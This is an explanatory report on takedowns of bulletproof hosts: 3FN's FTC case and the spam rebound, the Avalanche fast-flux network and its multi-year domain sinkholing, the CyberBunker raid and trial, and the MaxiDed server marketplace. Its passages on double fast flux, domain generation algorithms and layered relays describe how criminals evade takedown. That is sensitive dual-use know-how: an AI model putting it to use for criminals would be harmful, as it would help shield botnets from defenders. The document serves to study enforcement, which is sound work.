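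Recovering data did not make up for lost business. Ter-Saakov and a Spanish company tried to join the case to sue the FTC and four of its lawyers for unlawful seizure and for taking property without compensation. The FTC opposed them, and the court turned them down in its *Order Denying Motions to Intervene* (2010) but allowed them to comment on the final judgment.

The FTC asked for $2.16 million in illicit profits. Judge Whyte found the evidence thin and set a lower figure in the *Order Determining Amount of Disgorgement for Default Judgment* (2010). Pricewert's supposed representative had said its profit was no more than $30,000 a month, over more than six years. The judge treated half of this as illicit, which he considered a cautious estimate, and arrived at $1.08 million ($15,000 a month for 72 months).

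In April 2010 the court permanently banned 3FN's illegal activities in its *Order Appointing Liquidating Receiver and Entering Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2010). The receiver was to erase and sell the servers, then pay the costs of the receivership, the FTC's award and other claims, in that order. Ter-Saakov's claim against Pricewert, for more than $350,000, was in the last group. It took only a few days to get 3FN offline, but another ten months to close the company.

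### How far spam fell and when it returned

Spam fell on Thursday 4 June. Computerwoche reports that Marshal8e6 measured a 15% drop, while Google measured 30%, according to a blog post that CircleID (2009) quotes. Softpedia's *Drop in global spam levels not so significant* (2009) reports that Sophos noticed only a small decline and thought it might be normal variation.

Most of the fall came from Cutwail, a botnet that had grown after McColo closed. Symantec estimated that Cutwail sent up to 35% of the world's spam in May, according to the blog The Technology Avenue (2009). 3FN had hosted most or all of Cutwail's control servers, according to Spamhaus' *Impact on Cutwail of 3FN shutdown* (2009). The number of infected machines actively sending Cutwail spam dropped from more than 400,000 to about 150,000, according to SecureWorks figures reported by Softpedia. Marshal8e6 also noticed a dip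 in Mega-D activity. Softpedia's round-up mentions no effect on Rustock.

Spamhaus published a snapshot for 9 June from the CBL, a system that detects spam from botnets. A newer version of the Cutwail botnet had vanished completely for two periods of more than eight hours each, but by the time of the snapshot it was back at about a quarter of its earlier volume, apparently through new control servers at other providers. The older version had never quite disappeared but was not yet recovering. Packet Storm reported that MessageLabs saw a faster return, to a third of the botnet's original level after a few hours.

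These figures fit the fall in total spam reasonably well. If Cutwail sent 35% of all spam and lost between two thirds and three quarters of its output, the total would fall by 23 to 26%, which is between Marshal8e6's figure and Google's.

Cutwail probably recovered fully before the end of June. InternetNews' *Botnet Blight* reports that MessageLabs, by then part of Symantec, attributed 45.8% of June's spam to Cutwail, or about 75 billion messages a day. Its share may have risen partly because total spam fell, but even if the total had been a fifth lower than in May, Cutwail would have been sending slightly more than before.

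The recovery of total spam is harder to date. On 7 June, HITB's *Spam server shutdown has little effect* (2009) described it as already approaching its earlier level. Google's figures showed a slower recovery. By about 1 July, spam had risen 14% from its low point, which would put it at about 80% of its 4 June level. Yet Google's review in early 2010 said spam had recovered in less than a month. Both Google accounts can be right only if spam jumped in the first days of July, or if the later review used a looser definition of recovery. Spam had also been growing quickly, and Google's second-quarter average was 53% above its first-quarter average, so other senders may have filled much of the gap.

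All these measurements concern spam, which was only part of the FTC's case. The 2010 presentation gave no figures for what happened to the child abuse sites or the data-stealing malware.

### Why the effect was smaller than McColo's

Spamhaus noted that McColo had housed control servers for the five or six largest spam botnets, while 3FN's closure severely affected only one. That difference largely explains why total spam fell less, but not why Cutwail came back within hours when Srizbi had needed two weeks to regain contact with its machines.

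MessageLabs thought that spammers had learned from McColo to keep backup control channels. The FTC presentation, given at a forum in Nairobi in March 2010, similarly argued that criminals were learning and no longer needed centralised control servers. It described the drop in spam as "significant but temporary" and shutdowns of hosts as a temporary fix. The presentation carried a disclaimer that its views were not necessarily the Commission's.

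Backup servers explain Cutwail's quick return better than decentralised control does. The botnet went silent for hours when 3FN closed, so it still depended on a few servers. By August its control servers were believed to be at Real Host in Riga, although it is unclear whether they had moved there directly from San Jose. When Real Host lost its connection that month, Cutwail's activity fell by as much as 90%, according to a MessageLabs report quoted by CircleID. The botnet was back within 48 hours, according to iTnews' *MessageLabs spots resilient new breed of botnets*. Its operators had evidently become good at replacing their servers, and a US court order could not stop them from renting new ones in Latvia.

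## Avalanche, seized across many countries in 2016

Cutwail's operators had to replace their own servers whenever a host went down, but within a few years criminals could pay somebody else to do it. Avalanche, a bulletproof host that operated from 2008 to 2016, rented out a network whose addresses changed constantly, and about twenty malware families used it. On 30 November 2016, after four years of preparation, police dismantled it in an operation involving 30 countries. Avalanche does not seem to have come back, but some of the malware it had hosted later appeared on other networks. More than three years after the operation, infected machines at over two million IP addresses were still trying to connect to their old control servers.

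### A network for rent

Avalanche began as a phishing operation that lured people to fake websites to steal their bank passwords. Its network was the source of two-thirds of phishing attacks between July and December 2009, according to *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints* (Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues, 2020). As banks improved their security, the operators switched to malware that gave them control of victims' computers, then began renting their network to other criminals.

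Miedema (2022), in *Behind the Botnet*, reconstructed Avalanche's business from nearly 13 terabytes of data collected by German police. The data showed 59 customers, who stayed for 168 days on average. The U.S. Department of Justice's *GozNym Cyber-Criminal Network Operating Out of Europe Targeting American Entities Dismantled* reports more than 200 customers, presumably over a longer period. Customers paid $25 or $35 to register a domain name and $100 to $150 for a server.

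Avalanche's recorded income was small. Customers spent nearly $60,000 between June 2015 and early April 2016. Miedema calculates an average of $7,500 a month over eight months, but those dates span ten months, which would make the average about $6,000. The databases may not include everything Avalanche earned, but estimates of the damage caused by its customers reach hundreds of millions of euros.

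The network had three layers. The outermost consisted of machines that Avalanche had broken into by guessing weak passwords and used only to relay traffic. The second layer, servers rented from ordinary hosts, relayed the traffic again. The innermost layer held Avalanche's central control server and the servers from which customers ran their malware. Victims' computers contacted only the outermost layer, so a researcher who followed their connections would find a hacked machine that Avalanche could easily replace.

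Avalanche spread its rented servers across many hosts, unlike Srizbi, which had kept all its servers in one address block at McColo. Only two of the 16 servers in Avalanche's middle layer came from the same host. Avalanche also registered domain names through nine companies. Its central server appears to have copied its data to another machine every two hours. Avalanche checked Spamhaus's public blocklist to see which of its domains it needed to replace, and about 16% of the 916 domains in one database were marked as listed.

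Avalanche's central server regularly sent test requests through the whole network to make sure that it worked. This was a serious drawback because anyone who could tap a few of the servers could follow the requests from machine to machine and locate the others.

### Changing addresses and generated names

Before a computer can connect to a domain, it has to look up the domain's IP address on a name server, a machine that holds the addresses for that domain. In fast flux, the operator changes the domain's address every few minutes, so that it points to one hacked machine after another. Godinho explains in *On the Move* that in double fast flux, the operator also keeps changing the name server's address.

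Miedema's reconstruction of a lookup on Avalanche has four steps:

1. An infected computer looks up its control server's domain name and learns which name server to ask.
2. The name server's current address belongs to a hacked machine in the outermost layer, which most likely passes the question to a rented server in the middle layer.
3. The rented server consults Avalanche's database and sends back one of several current addresses.
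4. The infected computer connects to that address, which belongs to another hacked machine. This machine relays the traffic inwards to the customer's server.

Blocking one of these addresses achieves little, because the next lookup returns a different one. The domain name is a better target. If the registry (the organisation that runs a top-level domain such as .com) suspends the name, the lookup fails at the first step.

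The malware families on Avalanche also defended against this by generating their domain names with an algorithm, as Srizbi did for its fallback domains in 2008. The operator had to register only one of the names. The algorithm typically takes the current date as an input, so an infected computer and its operator can produce the same list without communicating. Names generated by the banking malware Nymaim worked for a single day, while Tiny Banker's never expired.

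Defenders who extract the algorithm from the malware can run it with future dates to get next year's domain names. They could do this for Avalanche because all its malware families used inputs known in advance. It would not have worked against Bedep, a malware family that Le Pochat and colleagues mention for comparison, because its algorithm uses exchange rates, which defenders can't predict.

### The operation of 30 November

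The investigation started in 2012 with an early form of ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for unlocking them. German police traced the emails that spread it to servers that changed every week or two. In the same year, the security company Symantec noticed that a ransomware program it was studying shared control servers with a banking malware family already under investigation in Germany, according to SC Media's *After takedown, are Avalanche and its malware families buried?*

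Police in Lüneburg and prosecutors in Verden led the case. They needed a warrant for every server they wanted to monitor, often from a foreign court, and many of the servers were encrypted. In 2014 they found a database of 18 million stolen email addresses and passwords. The FBI joined them in June 2015, and together they identified 16 suspects and two administrators.

INTERPOL's *'Avalanche' network dismantled in international cyber operation* (2016) reports that police arrested five people, searched 37 premises and seized 39 servers on the day of the operation. Hosts took another 221 servers offline after abuse notifications. The authorities seized, sinkholed or blocked more than 800,000 domain names and identified victims in more than 180 countries. INTERPOL counts 30 participating countries and the U.S. Department of Justice (2016) refers to investigators and prosecutors from more than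 40, but the arrests and searches took place in only four countries.

Avalanche's operators had designed their network to survive the loss of any one host, so they did not need hosts that would defy the police. Hosts therefore removed 85% of the 260 servers when notified. The network was hard to take down because all the servers had to be found and removed at the same time, so the preparation took years and the final step only days.

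The domain names required much more work than the servers. The Fraunhofer Institute FKIE, a German research centre, calculated which names the malware might use over the following year. Shadowserver's *Avalanche 1,2,3…* (2018) puts the total at 832,000, under 60 top-level domains in 57 jurisdictions. The investigators obtained court orders where the law provided for them and asked the registries to cooperate elsewhere. They had to act on the names and the servers together, because if they had seized only the servers, a customer could have set up a new one, registered the next day's domain name and regained control of the infected machines.

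### Sorting next year's domain names

The operation did not remove malware from anyone's computer. Le Pochat and colleagues put the botnet at about a million machines at the time, and these kept generating new domain names every day. The first set of blocks covered one year, so the authorities had to block more names in November 2017 and again in 2018. In 2018 they could not get court orders in Germany and relied on American ones and supporting letters from the German prosecutor. The 2019 round covered the next five years and almost two million names, bringing the total since 2016 to more than 4.3 million. Keeping the machines out of reach after 2024 would have required another round.

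Nobody had registered the vast majority of these domain names, so the registries blocked anyone from doing so. The few thousand that already had an owner were harder to deal with. Some belonged to criminals preparing to use them, and others to people who happened to have chosen a name that the malware would also generate. One malware family combined dictionary words into names such as "researchmadness", while Nymaim produced short strings such as "arbres", the French word for trees.

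The authorities had to decide whether to seize each domain name and redirect it to a sinkhole. Seizing an innocent domain would take somebody's website offline, and the owner might struggle to get it back, but missing a malicious one would let the operator regain control of part of the botnet.

In the 2017 round, prosecutors set aside the registered domain names that security organisations already controlled, then classified the remaining 2,542 by hand. They judged 1,397 (55%) to be innocent. In 2018 the proportion was 72%. If prosecutors had seized every registered name on the list, most of the owners affected would have done nothing wrong.

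Le Pochat and colleagues built a model to do part of this sorting. They could not use the standard methods for detecting malicious domains. The names were not yet in use, so there was no malware traffic to analyse, and visiting the websites might have alerted the criminals. Looking for bulk purchases did not help either, since an operator needs only one working name at a time.

They instead gave the model 36 facts about each name, including its length, how long the owner had held it, how often computers looked it up and how many of its pages the Internet Archive had saved. The model is a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The two most informative facts were the length of the registration period and the time since registration. Honest owners tend to keep a name for years, while criminals usually buy one shortly before they need it. Criminals could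 evade detection by registering names years before using them, but this would cost money and require them to plan that far ahead.

The model was not accurate enough on its own. When the researchers trained it on the 2017 decisions and tested it on the 2018 names, its accuracy was 84.3%, compared with 93.4% within 2017, because the patterns had changed between the two years. They then assumed that investigators would first classify 15% of the new names to provide extra training data, then check the names whose predicted classifications were least certain. This raised accuracy to 97.6%, and investigators would have had 66.2% less work than if they had classified every name by hand.

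The authorities used the model in the real 2019 operation, and it reduced manual work by 76.9%. The researchers did not calculate its accuracy for that year because the model had contributed to the decisions they would have tested it against.

The combined method was 97.6% accurate, but it missed 2.6% of malicious names, which would be about ten of the 402 in the 2018 round. Each one could have given an operator access to the machines that generated it. It also misjudged 2.3% of innocent names, or about 23 of the 1,014 in that round. Investigators can lower both rates by checking more names themselves, but then they save less time. With a target error rate of 0.5% instead of 2%, the model could decide only 36% of cases alone.

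### Infected machines in the sinkholes

Shadowserver ran the sinkholes for the operation and counted the addresses that contacted them. In the table, the figures up to 2018 come from Shadowserver's 2018 report, the May 2019 figure from its *Goznym Indictments* (2019), and the last figure from Le Pochat and colleagues.

| Period | IP addresses contacting the sinkholes | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
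| Year one, from November 2016 | About 100,000 a day | First operation |
| Year two, from November 2017 | About 1.3 million a day | Andromeda botnet added |
| August 2018 | More than 2 million a day | One more Andromeda domain added |
| Year three, from late 2018 | About 1.6 million a day | Blocks renewed |
| May 2019 | Roughly 2 million a day | |
| January 2020 | More than 2 million | Blocks extended by five years |

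These figures count infected machines that reached a sinkhole instead of a criminal, so they do not show that Avalanche recovered and grew to twenty times its former size. A high count means that many machines need cleaning and that the sinkholes are keeping many machines away from criminals. It does not measure the amount of fraud or spam.

Most of the increase came from Andromeda, malware that criminals used to install up to 80 other malware families. It had also run on Avalanche, but the police left it out of the 2016 operation to protect a separate investigation. According to Shadowserver's *Avalanche year two, this time with Andromeda* (2017), the FBI and its partners acted against it on 29 November 2017. Police in Belarus arrested a suspect, and the authorities shut down or seized seven control servers in six countries and sinkholed 1,500 domains. Two million addresses contacted the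 sinkholes within 48 hours.

The jump in August 2018 came after Shadowserver bought a Russian domain name that Andromeda used and immediately saw another two million addresses. An earlier operation had withdrawn the name from sale, so the defenders had not been able to acquire it in 2017, but it later came back on the market. The machines at those addresses were already infected, and any criminal who bought the name first could have tried to take them over. Shadowserver lost the name for a time in October and November, after somebody in Russia mistakenly reported it for abuse.

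The counts are also imprecise. Shadowserver's 2018 report gives 1.3 million addresses a day for the second year in one place and 2.5 million in another, where it refers to its "combined sinkholes". The first year's 100,000 a day is a tenth of the million machines that Le Pochat and colleagues estimated. A daily count misses computers that are switched off, and computers in the same home or office can share an address, but this may not explain the whole difference.

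Germany measured the clean-up better because it followed the same infections over time. *"Avalanche" botnet infrastructure*, published by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), reports that German infections linked to Avalanche were down to around 40% of the original figure after a year. This was a faster decline than elsewhere. In late 2018, Shadowserver looked at the worldwide figures for Andromeda and called the pace of the clean-up "disappointingly slow".

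Avalanche was harder to clean up than Srizbi, which had taken Microsoft's removal tool only weeks. The infections involved more than 20 kinds of malware, and some were on Android phones. Shadowserver sent daily lists of addresses to network operators and national response teams, who could notify the owners. Security companies provided removal tools, but someone had to read the warning and run them. The BSI urged even people who had not been notified to check their devices, since the criminals might regain control.

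By December 2018, Shadowserver was satisfied that the sinkholes and blocks had kept criminals away from the malware they had once run through Avalanche. This success lasted far longer than the effect of closing McColo or 3FN, but it was limited to infections that already existed in November 2016, or a year later for Andromeda. Customers could still infect new machines with a new version of their malware and control them through another host.

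### The alleged organiser and his customers

After the raids, a Europol official told the Associated Press that police had arrested "the top, the head of the snake", as SC Media reported. Aaron Shelmire of the security company Anomali expected a real decrease in activity from the arrests, because criminals who lose only their computers can carry on.

The U.S. Department of Justice describes Gennady Kapkanov as an administrator of Avalanche. When Ukrainian police came to search his apartment in Poltava, he fired an assault rifle through the door. According to the Kyiv Post's *Poltava court releases cyber-criminal suspect*, a local court released him two days later and he disappeared. KrebsOnSecurity (2019) reported that prosecutors had failed to file the proper charges.

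He remained free for almost 15 months. Police found him in Kyiv on 25 February 2018 with a passport under a false name, according to RFE/RL's *Ukraine Rearrests Alleged Mastermind Of Global Cybercrime Gang*. A court ordered him held for 60 days without bail, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Hacker wanted by 30 countries arrested in Ukraine* (2018). In May 2019 the U.S. Department of Justice said he was facing prosecution in Ukraine for providing hosting to criminals.

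Critics of the McColo shutdown had wanted police to arrest the people behind the botnets at the same time as they cut the connections. The Avalanche operation tried to do this, but police arrested only five people that day. Ukraine's acting police chief put the group at 27 people, according to UNIAN's *Avalanche network dismantled in international cyber operation*.

Prosecutors later charged some of Avalanche's customers. In May 2019 US prosecutors announced charges against members of a group that had used Avalanche to run GozNym, malware that steals online banking passwords. The group had infected more than 41,000 computers and tried to steal an estimated $100 million. Its alleged leader and his assistant faced prosecution in Georgia, and other members faced it in Ukraine, Moldova and the United States. Five more members were in Russia, where prosecutors could not reach them.

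### Where the malware went

Several of the malware families that had used Avalanche were active on other networks in the following years. Andromeda, the clearest case, still had seven working control servers a year after the operation, so its operator had either found new hosting or kept servers that the police had deliberately left alone.

The evidence on other malware families mostly concerns Dark Cloud, a rival fast-flux network. Talos' *Gozi ISFB remains active in 2018* (2018) found that Dark Cloud hosted control servers for Nymaim and campaigns spreading the banking malware Gozi. Avalanche had hosted Nymaim and a version of Gozi. But criminals had been renting space on Dark Cloud since at least 2014, according to Proofpoint's *Sandiflux*, so some may have used both networks before the takedown. Gozi's source code had also leaked several times, so the people spreading it in 2018 may not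 have been Avalanche's customers.

Criminals evidently found it easy to move between such networks. In December 2017 Proofpoint noticed a new one, SandiFlux, whose hacked machines were mostly in Romania and Bulgaria. By February 2018, one criminal group had moved to it from Dark Cloud. Proofpoint suspected that the same person ran both networks, which would have made the move easier.

Smoke Loader, another family on Avalanche's list, was also thriving. During a campaign in early 2018, Microsoft's antivirus software recorded more than 400,000 instances of it within 12 hours, according to Spamhaus' *Smoke Loader malware improves after Microsoft spoils its Campaign* (2018). Six years later, Godinho found a Smoke Loader botnet using a double fast-flux service that he traced to Dark Cloud and SandiFlux. Smoke Loader accounted for most of the service's domains whose purpose he could identify. But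 its developers sell it to other criminals, so its survival does not show that the same people were still using it.

None of these reports compares activity before and after November 2016, so one cannot calculate how far it fell or how long it took to recover, as one can for McColo, or say what share of Avalanche's customers gave up. The reports do establish that anyone who wanted to continue could find a replacement. In 2024 Godinho counted at least four bulletproof hosts openly advertising fast flux, and other sellers offered it privately for $200 to $700 a month. His 2025 conference talk, *The year is 2016, the name is SandiFlux (maybe)*, illustrates double fast flux with a Smoke Loader domain registered on 16 May 2025, eight and a half years after the police dismantled Avalanche.

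## CyberBunker, raided in Germany in 2019

CyberBunker, a bulletproof host, kept all of its servers in a former military bunker in Traben-Trarbach, western Germany, whereas Avalanche's operators had spread theirs over many hosts. Police seized the bunker on 26 September 2019, and a court later convicted eight people of running CyberBunker. Nobody measured where the customers went. Thousands of infected computers were still contacting CyberBunker's addresses months later, but no server remained to answer them.

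### From one bunker to another

Herman Johan Xennt, a Dutchman, started CyberBunker around 2000 in a former NATO bunker in the Netherlands. According to Krebs on Security (2019), firefighters called to a fire there in 2002 found an ecstasy laboratory. Guido Blaauw, who bought the building in 2011, said Xennt failed to get a business licence the year after the fire. From then on the servers were in Amsterdam, although the company kept telling customers they were underground.

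Dark Reading's *Cybercrime Infrastructure Never Really Dies* reports that police closed the Dutch operation in 2013. A 2023 judgment by Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) instead describes a gradual move, in which a foundation chaired by Xennt bought the German site in June 2013 and the group then moved its Dutch servers there in stages. According to Blaauw, CyberBunker had already lost the use of one bunker and kept operating for a decade without it.

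The new bunker had five underground floors and more than 300 rooms. Most of its IP addresses were registered to a Dutch shell company, so police who looked one up found the wrong host. CyberBunker promised to host anything except child pornography and terrorism, and to keep customers online "no matter what" as long as they paid. Customers ordered by email without giving a name and paid more than 90% of the rent in bitcoin.

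Staff left about 80% of abuse complaints unread and ignored most of the others. Occasionally they replied under false names, promising that the abuse would stop, then offered the customer a new IP address or a paid service to hide the old one. When a police enquiry revealed that one server held a drug market, Xennt destroyed the server's hard disk.

In a few cases the operators switched off a server after repeated complaints, but only because they worried that their upstream provider might otherwise block their addresses or disconnect the whole bunker. The provider apparently never did either. Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld (2021), in *CyberBunker 2.0*, checked archived routing data from June 2013 until the raid and found that each of the host's address blocks kept the same upstream providers throughout. McColo's upstream providers, by contrast, dropped it within about a day of seeing the evidence.

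### Customers who left before the raid

The largest customer described in the judgment was Wall Street Market, a darknet market (reachable only with software that hides where it is hosted). Users made nearly 240,000 drug sales there, worth about €41 million. By 2019 its operators were earning €100,000 to €150,000 a month in commission and paying CyberBunker €3,735 in rent, so they could easily have afforded a more expensive host.

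Kopp and colleagues note that prosecutors also named Flugsvamp, a market that allegedly handled about 90% of Sweden's online drug trade. The BGH gives dates for five other services.

| Service | Period at CyberBunker | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Cannabis Road, a darknet market | January to October 2014 | Dutch police shut it down |
| Fraudsters, a forum trading in drugs, counterfeit money and stolen data | Three periods between August 2016 and March 2017 | It moved to other hosts and ran until February 2018 |
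| A botnet | Until December 2016 | Xennt switched off its servers after an abuse complaint |
| Two shops selling synthetic drugs | December 2016 to October 2017 | Last established sale in October 2017 |
| Wall Street Market | October 2016 to May 2019 | Authorities seized a server |

None of these services is known to have been active at CyberBunker in the four months before the raid. Dark Reading credits the raid with closing several darknet markets, but these services can't have been among them.

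The forum Fraudsters barely depended on CyberBunker. Its operators regularly changed hosts, sometimes daily, to cover their tracks. Prosecutors charged CyberBunker's staff over 1,133 offences committed through the forum, but only 214 of them took place while CyberBunker hosted it.

### The raid and the evidence

The investigation had taken about five years, according to DW's *Dark web Cyberbunker trial breaks new ground* (2020). The raid involved 600 police according to Kopp and colleagues, and more than 650 according to Dark Reading. Krebs on Security reported that police seized more than 200 servers and arrested seven people outside the bunker, while six others remained under investigation. *Cyberbunker 2.0* (Lalji and Ullrich, 2020) puts the seized data at more than two petabytes.

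Krebs mentioned a report that police had seized $41 million. That figure may actually be the turnover of Wall Street Market, since the courts could trace only about €1.03 million in rent to Xennt.

The German police gathered evidence and made arrests, both of which critics had found lacking in the McColo takedown. The evidence helped convict CyberBunker's operators but rarely led to its customers, who had never given their names. By December 2021, prosecutors had opened 227 cases against customers but had dropped most of them because they couldn't identify the people involved, according to a news report quoted by Dissent (2021) in *Darknet operators of “cyber bunker” convicted and sentenced in Germany*.

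### The trial and a host's liability

The trial opened in Trier in October 2020. Prosecutors accused eight people of aiding about 249,000 crimes, most of them drug sales. In December 2021 the court convicted all eight of membership in a criminal organisation but acquitted them of aiding their customers' crimes. Xennt received five years and nine months in prison. Six others received sentences ranging from two years and four months to four years and three months, and the eighth received a one-year suspended sentence. Both sides appealed, and in September 2023 the BGH upheld the convictions and the acquittals.

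Under German law, a person is guilty of aiding a crime only if they know its essential features, or at least accept the possibility of a crime with those features. Expecting that some customer will commit some crime online is not enough. CyberBunker's staff took care not to find out what was on the servers, and they learned about particular markets too late for the charges to succeed. Xennt discovered what Cannabis Road was on 26 August 2014, two days after the last sale in the indictment. He kept hosting it, but what he learned then did not make his earlier help a crime.

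Safferling (2023), in *Doppelter Gehilfenvorsatz bei Bereitstellen von IT-Infrastruktur für Betreiber illegaler Handelsplattformen im Internet*, notes that the judges saw no need to relax this rule for cybercrime. They left it to parliament to close any gap. Parliament had already made it an offence to run a criminal trading platform online, but that law took effect in October 2021, too late for this case.

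For the membership charge, prosecutors had to show that the group's purpose included committing crimes. CyberBunker's advertising helped them because it promised to keep customers online "no matter what". Keeping that promise meant continuing to host customers even after learning of a specific crime, which is knowingly aiding that crime. Each member only had to know that this was part of the plan, or accept that it might be.

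The defendants could not rely on the rule that protects hosts from liability for content they do not know about. The BGH reasoned that the rule covers neutral storage, whereas CyberBunker also sold concealment from the authorities, and that the plan was to keep hosting content after the staff learned of it. The FTC had made a similar argument against 3FN.

The ruling makes it easier to convict people who openly sell protection from the police, but it is much less useful against a host that keeps quiet about its intentions and avoids learning what its customers do.

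### How much of the hosting was illicit

The Trier court calculated that 83.86% of CyberBunker's customers had used their servers for crime. It compared the number of seized servers containing incriminating material with the number known to have been rented. The BGH rejected this figure because some customers rented several servers while others shared one, and because the calculation covered only the day of the raid, out of more than six years. The BGH still accepted that the great majority of the rented space was used for crime.

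Kopp and colleagues studied CyberBunker from outside, using data collected while it was still running. They started with three drug shops named by prosecutors, looked up their old IP addresses, and used Spamhaus records to find the rest of CyberBunker's address blocks. They then searched weekly lookups of about 200 million domain names, made between 2016 and 2019, for domains that had pointed to those blocks. They found 1,159, nearly 70% of them on just 18 IP addresses.

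The researchers found archived pages for 468 of these domains and sorted them by hand.

| Content of the archived page | Domains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blogs, with automatically generated text to attract visitors | 152 | 32% |
| Parked domains | 112 | 24% |
| No category, such as empty pages and errors | 77 | 16% |
| Shops, including sellers of fake goods | 37 | 8% |
| Drugs | 33 | 7% |
| Business services | 31 | 7% |
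| Other | 26 | 6% |

Only 7% of the pages were openly about drugs. Adding all the other shops brings the share to 15%, and adding the junk blogs brings it to 47%, though junk blogs are not necessarily illegal.

These shares are well below the court's figure, probably because the researchers could see only part of the business. They searched ordinary domain names, which darknet markets don't need, so they would have missed a customer like Wall Street Market. Lalji and Ullrich report that one website seized by police listed more than 6,000 darknet sites. Control servers don't need a public web page, and 60% of the domains had no archived page to examine.

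The study doesn't give the share of traffic that was illicit. The researchers had traffic samples from a large internet provider and an internet exchange, covering six weeks in June and July 2019. The samples didn't include the contents of any message, so the researchers could only look for unusual patterns, and they found two.

The first was heavy use of SSH, a protocol for logging in to machines remotely, which appeared more often than encrypted web traffic. Someone at CyberBunker was scanning routers across about 22.5 million addresses for a weakness in SSH.

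The second pattern was in the size of the packets, the small units in which data travels. Web servers normally send very small packets to set up a connection and large ones to deliver a page. CyberBunker also sent many medium-sized packets of 200 to 300 bytes, unlike the two large hosts used for comparison. These could have been short commands to infected computers, and they went to about 400 networks that may have contained such machines. But this is only a plausible guess, because the researchers could not read the packets.

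### Calls to a dead address

After the police took the servers, CyberBunker's owners sold all three of their IP address blocks, about 2,300 addresses, to pay their legal costs. The buyer was Legaco Networks, a Dutch company that trades in addresses. Legaco agreed to temporarily route the blocks' traffic to a SANS Internet Storm Center honeypot, a server set up to record whatever contacts it.

Lalji (2020) analysed the traffic that arrived in *Real-Time Honeypot Forensic Investigation on a German Organized Crime Network*. Lalji told CyberWire's *Like anything these days, you have to disinfect it first* (2020) that the analysis came about nine months after the raid, which fits the paper's publication in June 2020. The traffic was recorded earlier, during one week in April according to Vumetric's *Honeypot behind sold-off IP subnet shows Cyberbunker biz hosted all kinds of* (2020), and Lalji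 writes in the paper that the arrests came six months before the analysis.

Lalji examined about four hours of traffic from each of seven days, 40 to 50 gigabytes in total. The honeypot ignored email, which might have been evidence for the police. It also sent back no commands or working pages, because many of those connecting were victims and a reply might have harmed them further.

More than 7,000 IP addresses were sending similar requests to a handful of CyberBunker's old addresses. The requests used the format of IRC, an old chat system that botnets have often used to pass on orders. They contained nearly 2,000 different computer names, some of which suggested home or office machines. When Lalji followed a single name, its requests came exactly 90 seconds apart, so a program was almost certainly making them. Counting addresses doesn't give a reliable number of infected machines, and neither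 does counting names, because two computers can share a name.

Requests also kept arriving for phishing pages that imitated Apple, PayPal and the Royal Bank of Canada. One page's domain name no longer worked, but archived scans linked its old IP address to 54 other apparent phishing domains. Other requests were for banners from getmyads.com, an advertising network that seems to have promoted adult sites, some possibly involving child abuse. Most of the banner requests came from a search engine's crawler, so they are weak evidence of how many people were still seeing the advertisements.

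Brazil was the largest source of traffic, but Lalji explained in Dark Reading that much of it came from a few large sources, some of them connected with domain name lookups. This casts doubt on the article's inference that Brazil had many CyberBunker customers. Lalji filtered out the scans and password guessing that any internet address receives, and warned that the remaining requests were strong indications rather than proof.

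The volume of traffic can't show how far activity fell either. The honeypot received about 2 megabits a second. Kopp and colleagues give an average of 4.5 megabits a second while the host was running, but their total of 18.9 terabytes in six weeks works out at about 42 megabits a second. Their figures also count traffic in both directions and include only what was sampled at two points.

Like the sinkhole counts after Avalanche, the calls to CyberBunker show that computers were still infected, but not that anyone still controlled them. The machines Lalji observed had probably lost their operator, in some cases perhaps long before the raid. An operator who had moved to a new host would normally have given the infected computers a new address, and most would then have stopped calling the old one. The machines were still a danger, because a later owner of the old addresses could have tried to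 take control of them.

The honeypot would not have detected customers who moved successfully. Finding them would have required looking for the same sites and botnets on other networks. Kopp and colleagues had a list of 1,159 domains and a method for finding where each one pointed, but they applied the method only to the period before the raid. Repeating the lookups for a few months afterwards would have shown which domains came back and at which hosts, though not what happened to the darknet markets.

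The only hint of a return is an archived copy of getmyads.com from late 2019. It shows a banner reading "Seized Back By the Government of Cyberbunker", apparently a reply to the notices that police had placed on other sites. Somebody still controlled the domain and had found a server for it, but the banner doesn't show that the network, which had been most active between 2016 and 2018, was operating again.

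## MaxiDed and a Dutch host: what seized company records show

Outside observers could see only part of CyberBunker's business, but researchers have studied two other hosts using company records that Dutch investigators seized. In *Platforms in Everything*, Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) studied MaxiDed, an online server marketplace that police closed in May 2018. In *Tickets to Hide*, Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2026) studied how a Dutch host with its own data centre dealt with 1.3 million complaints. They do not name the company, which investigators raided in 2020 and which was still trading in 2025. MaxiDed's accounts help explain why losing a server costs criminals so little, and the Dutch host's files show which threats made it act on complaints.

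### From owning a network to reselling servers

McColo and other early bulletproof hosts rented out servers on their own networks. So much abuse came from these networks that defenders could identify and block them, and upstream providers knew whom to disconnect. Later hosts rented servers from lawful companies and resold them, which mixed their customers' traffic with that of the companies' other customers.

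Researchers responded by looking for abuse in smaller blocks of addresses. A company that passes part of its address space to a reseller is supposed to record this in WHOIS, the public register of who holds which addresses. According to an earlier study that Bijmans and colleagues cite, 80.3% of the addresses on Spamhaus's blocklist in 2016 were in blocks a provider had passed on to someone else.

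Arnold dates the first layered businesses of this kind to 2008 or earlier and reports that the shift sped up mainly among hosts in Western countries. Hosts that own everything seem to last longer where police are less effective, most notably in Russia.

MaxiDed had no AS or addresses to replace, but even a host with its own AS is cheap to restart. Mahjoub (2018), in *Criminal Abuse in RIPE IP space*, put the cost of entering the business at under about $2,000, including an offshore company, an AS number, leased addresses and a website. The last step Mahjoub describes is to shut down, move elsewhere and repeat.

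### How the marketplace worked

MaxiDed was legally based in Dominica, a Caribbean island state. It began as a small ordinary host and started advertising servers for abusive uses in 2011. By May 2018 its web shop had 2,921 such offers, compared with 55 at the largest of five similar hosts that researchers had studied earlier.

Outside merchants supplied nearly all of these offers. A merchant copied an offer from a lawful host's retail or auction site, added a markup and listed it in MaxiDed's shop, marking which of 12 kinds of abuse the server allowed. The merchant rented the server only after the customer had paid. MaxiDed kept 20% of the price. The median price of a physical server that allowed abuse was $146 a month, of which MaxiDed got about $29 and the merchant about $117. The merchant had to pay the lawful host from that share.

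The merchants risked losing their accounts with lawful hosts, but they didn't have to find customers or take payments. MaxiDed did both, and in return had no dealings with most of the companies whose servers it sold. If one of those companies shut down a server early, the customer lost the remaining rent. Customers did not know that the merchants existed, and a lawful host would usually have seen a merchant as just another retail customer.

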